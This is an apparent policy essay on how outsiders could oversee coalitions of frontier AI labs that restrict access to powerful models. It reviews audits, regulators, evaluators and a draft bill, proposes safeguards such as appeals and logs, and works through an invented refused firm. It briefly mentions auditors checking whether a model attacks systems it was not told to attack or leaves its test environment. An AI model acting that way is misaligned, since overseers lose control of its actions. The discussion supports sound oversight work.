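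The main difficulty with relying on a government is that it answers only to its own citizens, while people everywhere use the same encryption and much of the same software. Government agencies can also have conflicting interests. The NSA protects American systems but also breaks foreign encryption to gather intelligence, so a weakness that everyone else wants to repair may be useful to it. In 2014 NIST withdrew a random number generator after leaked documents suggested that the NSA had built a back door into it. Soghoian notes that many cryptographers still mistrust the agency, even though it provided the most useful technical information in December.

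People outside a coalition can claim a say in its decisions because they bear the consequences, and they often know things that insiders do not. Open-source maintainers knew before Anthropic did that they could not handle so many reports. The same argument is the strongest part of the Chinese criticism. China Daily was criticizing Amodei's pacing plan when it complained about a "club" that sets its rules before inviting guests, but the complaint applies at least as well to the December disclosures. Two American companies and their government decided what Chinese banks would learn, even though those banks also depend on encryption.

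But a coalition cannot keep a secret if it consults everyone about it. Some outsiders also want access for reasons largely unrelated to safety, such as catching up with a competitor. A Chinese bank has a strong claim to a warning, but the method of attack would clearly be useful to China's intelligence services. The blogger thezvi argues that such discoveries could have terrifying consequences if closed American models did not have a large lead, which is a reason to keep the details from rival states as well as criminals.

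These objections are easier to meet if different parties make different decisions. A lab could withhold a model immediately on its own judgement, but need a public authority's approval to keep withholding it after, say, 60 days. Outsiders could comment on the membership criteria before they took effect, since attackers learn almost nothing from knowing that a programme favours hospitals over advertising firms. Refused applicants could also appeal. The person hearing the appeal would not need to know how the model finds flaws or how an attack on encryption works, because the dispute would be about the applicant's own security, staff and users.

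## How outsiders can check these arrangements

An appeal of that kind would examine how a coalition treats an applicant, whereas most oversight of frontier labs examines their models. An auditor may test whether a model helps people build weapons or stays inside its test environment, but the model can pass while the lab offers it only to companies that own shares in the lab. To check a coalition, an outsider needs to know whom it admits, what its members tell each other and whom they refuse to serve.

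The table shows how far each existing or proposed channel could help with that.

| Channel | What it can see | What it can compel | What it publishes | Does it reach a coalition's choices? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors under the White House Accord | Whatever each company shows its own auditor | Nothing, since the accord is voluntary | No duty to publish audits announced | No |
| FTC inquiry | Records of incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy | Documents and testimony | Nothing yet | Only if the FTC widens it |
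| European Commission, under the AI Act | Model documentation, incidents, safety practices | Documents, evaluations, withdrawal of a model, fines | Little about individual cases so far | It could ask how a lab distributes a model |
| California's 2025 frontier AI law | Safety frameworks, reports of serious incidents | Reports, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation | Companies' frameworks; anonymous yearly totals from 2027 | General limits on a model's use, but not who gets it |
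| Evaluators inside labs | As much as the lab allows | Nothing | Whatever they agree with the lab | Only if their contract covers it |
| Anthropic's draft federal bill | Safety plans, tests, incidents | Outside reviews and reports; a court could halt a model | Safety plans and reports on new models | Government suspensions, but apparently not a lab's own choices |

### Audits under the White House Accord

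President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI.) Under the accord, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies should have technical controls on their models, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives both sets of reports. These checks would all concern how models behave, so an auditor would examine whether Mythos Preview attacks systems it was not told to attack, but not why JPMorganChase got it before other banks.

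On 3 December the companies and the government's AI task force agreed on deadlines. CNA reported that each company is to form its internal team and hire an auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for its controls by 31 January 2027. The companies "will aim to" have the board committees meet by the January date too. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a Semafor report that the meeting "adds heft" to the accord. The meeting probably does strengthen the accord, because outsiders can now notice a missed deadline.

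Outsiders will find the audits harder to judge. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord creates no common government-appointed auditor or single testing method, so six auditors could apply six different standards. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* adds that nobody can legally enforce the accord, and that Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting without signing. Two of the Frontier Model Forum's six members therefore did not promise to hire an auditor.

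The accord also creates a new coalition to check, because its signatories are competitors who agreed, with the government's approval, to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. The December timetable covers audits and board committees but has no rules for those meetings, such as requirements to publish minutes or invite smaller developers. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller labs were already unhappy in August, when the government kept its rules for frontier models private.

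The task force may be easier to reach. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), it will consult consumers, public interest groups and critical infrastructure providers as well as AI companies, and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or around 1 February 2027. A hospital or a small security firm could ask it to examine access to restricted models. The task force has also told AI companies to report safety incidents immediately, but this does not cover decisions to refuse an applicant access.

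### What regulators are asking

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the American body best equipped to get evidence from an unwilling lab. However, the inquiry it confirmed on 30 September concerns consumer protection rather than coalitions between developers. The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms* describes an investigation into whether AI companies broke laws against unfair and deceptive practices. On 14 October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil subpoenas of more than 50 pages each. Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that the FTC wanted documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. It then demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). By early November it had announced no action against either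 company.

The FTC has examined AI partnerships before. Keith (2026), in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, contrasts the agency's current inquiry with its 2024 inquiry into the ties between Microsoft and OpenAI and between Anthropic and its investors Amazon and Google. The 2024 inquiry ended in a public staff report in January 2025. Outsiders would probably learn more from a similar study of Glasswing or the Forum than from any other step an American agency could take under existing law.

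In August, the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, did not seem to think this was urgent. Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026) reported that he called competition between model developers "pretty ferocious" and worried more about chips, power and construction. But he said this before Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver, and his suspicion of that request suggests he might now look harder at cooperation between labs.

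The European Commission has had enforcement powers over general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, order a company to withdraw it and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has so far asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they have had, how these affected the EU and what the companies changed afterwards. Companies must also document how they distribute a model, so the Commission could ask how a restricted programme works. However, the AI Act does not give it a test for whether a company chose the programme's members fairly.

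In an open letter that Uuk summarises, civil society groups and researchers complained that the EU AI Act's most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and they want the EU to be able to verify those claims. Outsiders are represented on the Act's Advisory Forum, but it can only advise. In November the Forum elected one co-chair from a digital rights group and another from a Portuguese AI company.

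The Commission's older competition powers may be more useful to an excluded firm. A firm with a legitimate interest can formally complain about an agreement that affects EU markets. If the Commission rejects the complaint, it must give reasons, and the firm can challenge the rejection in court. However, this process doesn't give the firm a right to know why the lab excluded it.

American states mostly require labs to describe their safety work. California's 2025 law makes large developers publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. They must also publish any general restrictions on a model's use when they release it. Audits of such frameworks would check whether a lab kept its published promises, so they would cover a coalition only if the lab had promised something about access. California may soon go further. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered an expert group to recommend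 stronger laws and faster independent oversight, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026).

State attorneys general can also sue. Eight states sued OpenAI in October over ChatGPT's safety for children. Attorneys general could similarly bring an antitrust case against a coalition, and much of the evidence might then become public.

### Evaluators inside the labs

Amodei has proposed giving outside evaluators permanent access to labs. They could then see things that a regulator would have to demand, such as messages in which employees discuss whether to admit an applicant. But evaluators are there to assess safety, and a lab could reasonably refuse to show them commercial correspondence unless their contract covered it.

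The lab can also withdraw voluntary access. Anthropic decided not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to the UK AI Security Institute for testing before release, which Fladgate calls a first for a major model. A British parliamentary committee wants to give the institute a legal basis, which could make such a refusal harder if the law also required labs to cooperate.

Competitors may also evaluate each other. OpenAI and Anthropic are negotiating a binding agreement under which they would look for weaknesses in each other's commercially available models and promise not to keep each other's data. A rival has the skill and motive to find faults in a model, but much less reason to complain that both labs turned away the same small competitor.

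Evaluators may also come under investigation. Capelouto and Gold (2026) reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* that the FTC's inquiry covers METR, an independent group that tests AI systems. OpenAI and Anthropic had both used METR to analyse safety incidents, so the FTC may only want information from METR. If other evaluators expect subpoenas too, some may become more careful about what they write down.

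### What Congress might add

Anthropic has shared a draft safety bill with members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review the largest developers and would have to report certain imminent dangers within 72 hours. To block a model, the government would need an order from a federal judge, and would have to show that the model could soon cause more than $1 billion in damage or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people.

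If the court requirement applied to export orders like the one in June, the Commerce Department would have to justify the next suspension to a judge, and other agencies could not suspend a model at all. But Baker Botts mentions no provision on how labs choose the members of a restricted programme or what they agree among themselves. The bill is an early draft, and Congress is considering several competing proposals.

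The antitrust exemption that senators tried to add to the defence bill would affect joint conduct more directly, by removing a check on it. If lawmakers revive it, or renew the exemption for sharing cyber-threat information, they could require something in exchange.

### Seven safeguards

The following safeguards concern a coalition's choices rather than its members' models. They would not all need a new law.

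| Safeguard | Abuse it addresses | Cost to security | Who could impose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published admission criteria | Favouring investors or customers in the name of security | Impostors learn what to imitate | The lab, or the US government for the tier it helps to review |
| An expiry date | Keeping a restriction after the danger has passed | Release before safeguards are ready, if the lab cannot renew | The lab or Congress |
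| Reasons and an appeal | Arbitrary refusals, or refusals that a competitor asked for | Detailed reasons could reveal how vetting works | The lab, a standards body or Congress |
| Limits on commercial use of early access | Using a security programme to take customers from excluded rivals | Customers may wait longer for protective products | The lab in its contracts, or a court |
| A neutral body to filter shared data | Learning rivals' plans, or treating a competitor as an attacker | Delay, and another place for attackers to break into | Members of the exchange, or Congress as a condition of an exemption |
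| Logs open to a regulator | Secret promises between members, or a partner's veto over newcomers | A stolen log would show who has access | Congress, a state, or an agency in a settlement |
| Public figures on errors and exclusions | Repeated mistakes that outsiders cannot see | Very little, if members publish totals after a delay | Members, a state or Congress |

The main effect of an expiry date is that a lab has to justify continuing a restriction, whereas at present outsiders have to persuade it to end one. If a restriction ended automatically after 90 days, the lab might justify renewing it by showing that its safeguards still failed and that no public model was as capable.

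Limits on commercial use are the hardest to write, because a security company protects its customers by improving the product it sells them. A narrow rule could still work. Members could put new protections into their products immediately, but would have to report any flaws they find to whoever maintains the software. They could not scan a competitor's product and show the results to the competitor's customers before the competitor has finished a fix.

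A neutral body would filter each lab's detection signatures, removing customers' names and anything about future products. It would also check whether a signature shows a danger to the public or only a breach of someone's terms of service. The Forum's staff would struggle to look neutral, since its members fund it. The neutral body should test a sample of signatures itself, because GIFCT's members rarely gave feedback on each other's entries.

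Logs matter because even a regulator with subpoena powers can only demand records that exist. A useful entry would list the date of a decision, the criterion the lab applied and any partners it consulted. It would not need to describe a flaw or an attack.

Published acceptance figures could show outsiders where to look more closely. Suppose a programme accepts 45 of 60 large companies (75%) and 30 of 120 small ones (25%). The gap does not prove bias, because large companies may have better security. But if the figures also showed that most of the rejected small companies had met the published security requirements, the lab would need to explain why it rejected them.

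### A small firm refused access

Harrow Lane is an invented company whose 14 employees test hospital software for flaws. It asks a lab for access to a restricted model that can write exploits. Three weeks later, the lab turns it down without giving a reason. The lab has admitted a competitor with 3,000 employees, which mentions its access in its advertising.

Today Harrow Lane could read the programme's published requirements and its competitor's advertisements, but it could not find out which requirement it had failed, whether its competitor had met the same one, or whether the competitor had commented on its application. It could apply again, try another lab or use a weaker public model. The lab's auditor under the White House Accord would check the model, not the decision to refuse Harrow Lane. Harrow Lane could complain to the FTC, but the FTC would not have to act.

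The testing firm could also sue, but it would struggle to get evidence. Before it could obtain the lab's internal messages, it would have to allege facts that made an unlawful agreement plausible, and those facts might exist only in the messages. Even if it found those facts, it would probably have to show that hospitals were worse off, which would be difficult if they could hire a dozen other testing firms.

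With the safeguards in place, the lab would have, say, a week to tell Harrow Lane which criterion it failed. Suppose the lab replies that Harrow Lane does not record how its employees use powerful tools. If that is true, the refusal was sensible, and Harrow Lane can fix the problem and apply again.

If Harrow Lane does keep such records, it can appeal to a reviewer who can read the lab's log. The log might show that the competitor kept no records either, and that it had advised the lab against admitting small testing firms. In that case, the reviewer could order a new decision, and a regulator would have evidence of a possible agreement to exclude Harrow Lane, which the firm could not have found alone. In the meantime, the competitor would have to report the flaws it found to the makers of the hospital software rather than save them for a sales pitch to Harrow Lane's clients.

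If the appeal took four weeks, the whole process would last eight weeks, or about half of a four-month head start. That is much quicker than a lawsuit or a business review letter, but Harrow Lane could still lose a contract while it waited. It would also never see its competitor's file, only the reviewer's conclusion about it.

### What attackers could learn, and how long review takes

Labs can object that these safeguards would help attackers and slow defenders. A spy can use a list of members to choose whose employees to target, and in April outsiders got into Mythos Preview with the help of someone at a contractor. An impostor who learns why a lab rejected him can prepare a better application. MiniMax adapted its campaign within a day, so a filter that took two days to clear a signature might deliver it too late.

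These are good reasons to keep technical details secret and to let labs act before anyone reviews their decisions. Publishing criteria doesn't interfere with either, and Anthropic already publishes the requirements for each of its access tiers. Attackers would also learn very little from yearly totals. Restrictions can have an expiry date without weakening security, as long as the lab can renew them when the danger remains.

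Labs should give rejected applicants reasons and a chance to appeal, but a lab that suspects an applicant of working for a hostile government should be able to explain this only to the reviewer. Appeals would add little work. If a programme turned down 400 applicants a year and a quarter of them appealed, one reviewer spending a day on each case could hear them all in less than half a year.

The objection is more damaging to a filter that has to approve every warning. Labs should be able to send urgent signatures directly and have the filter check them afterwards, as long as recipients find their own evidence before blocking anyone. A complete ban on commercial use would also fail, because it would keep new protections from the customers who need them, so any ban should be narrow. A public list of every hospital or power company with access could be too useful to attackers, but a regulator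 could hold the full list in confidence.

Coalitions can keep logs even when they must act quickly and in secret. In December, OpenAI, Anthropic and the American government had to decide quickly whom to tell about weaknesses in encryption, and waiting for an outside reviewer could have been dangerous. Recording whom they briefed, and when, would have taken minutes. A regulator could then have used the record to check whether any company had exploited the early warning to win customers.
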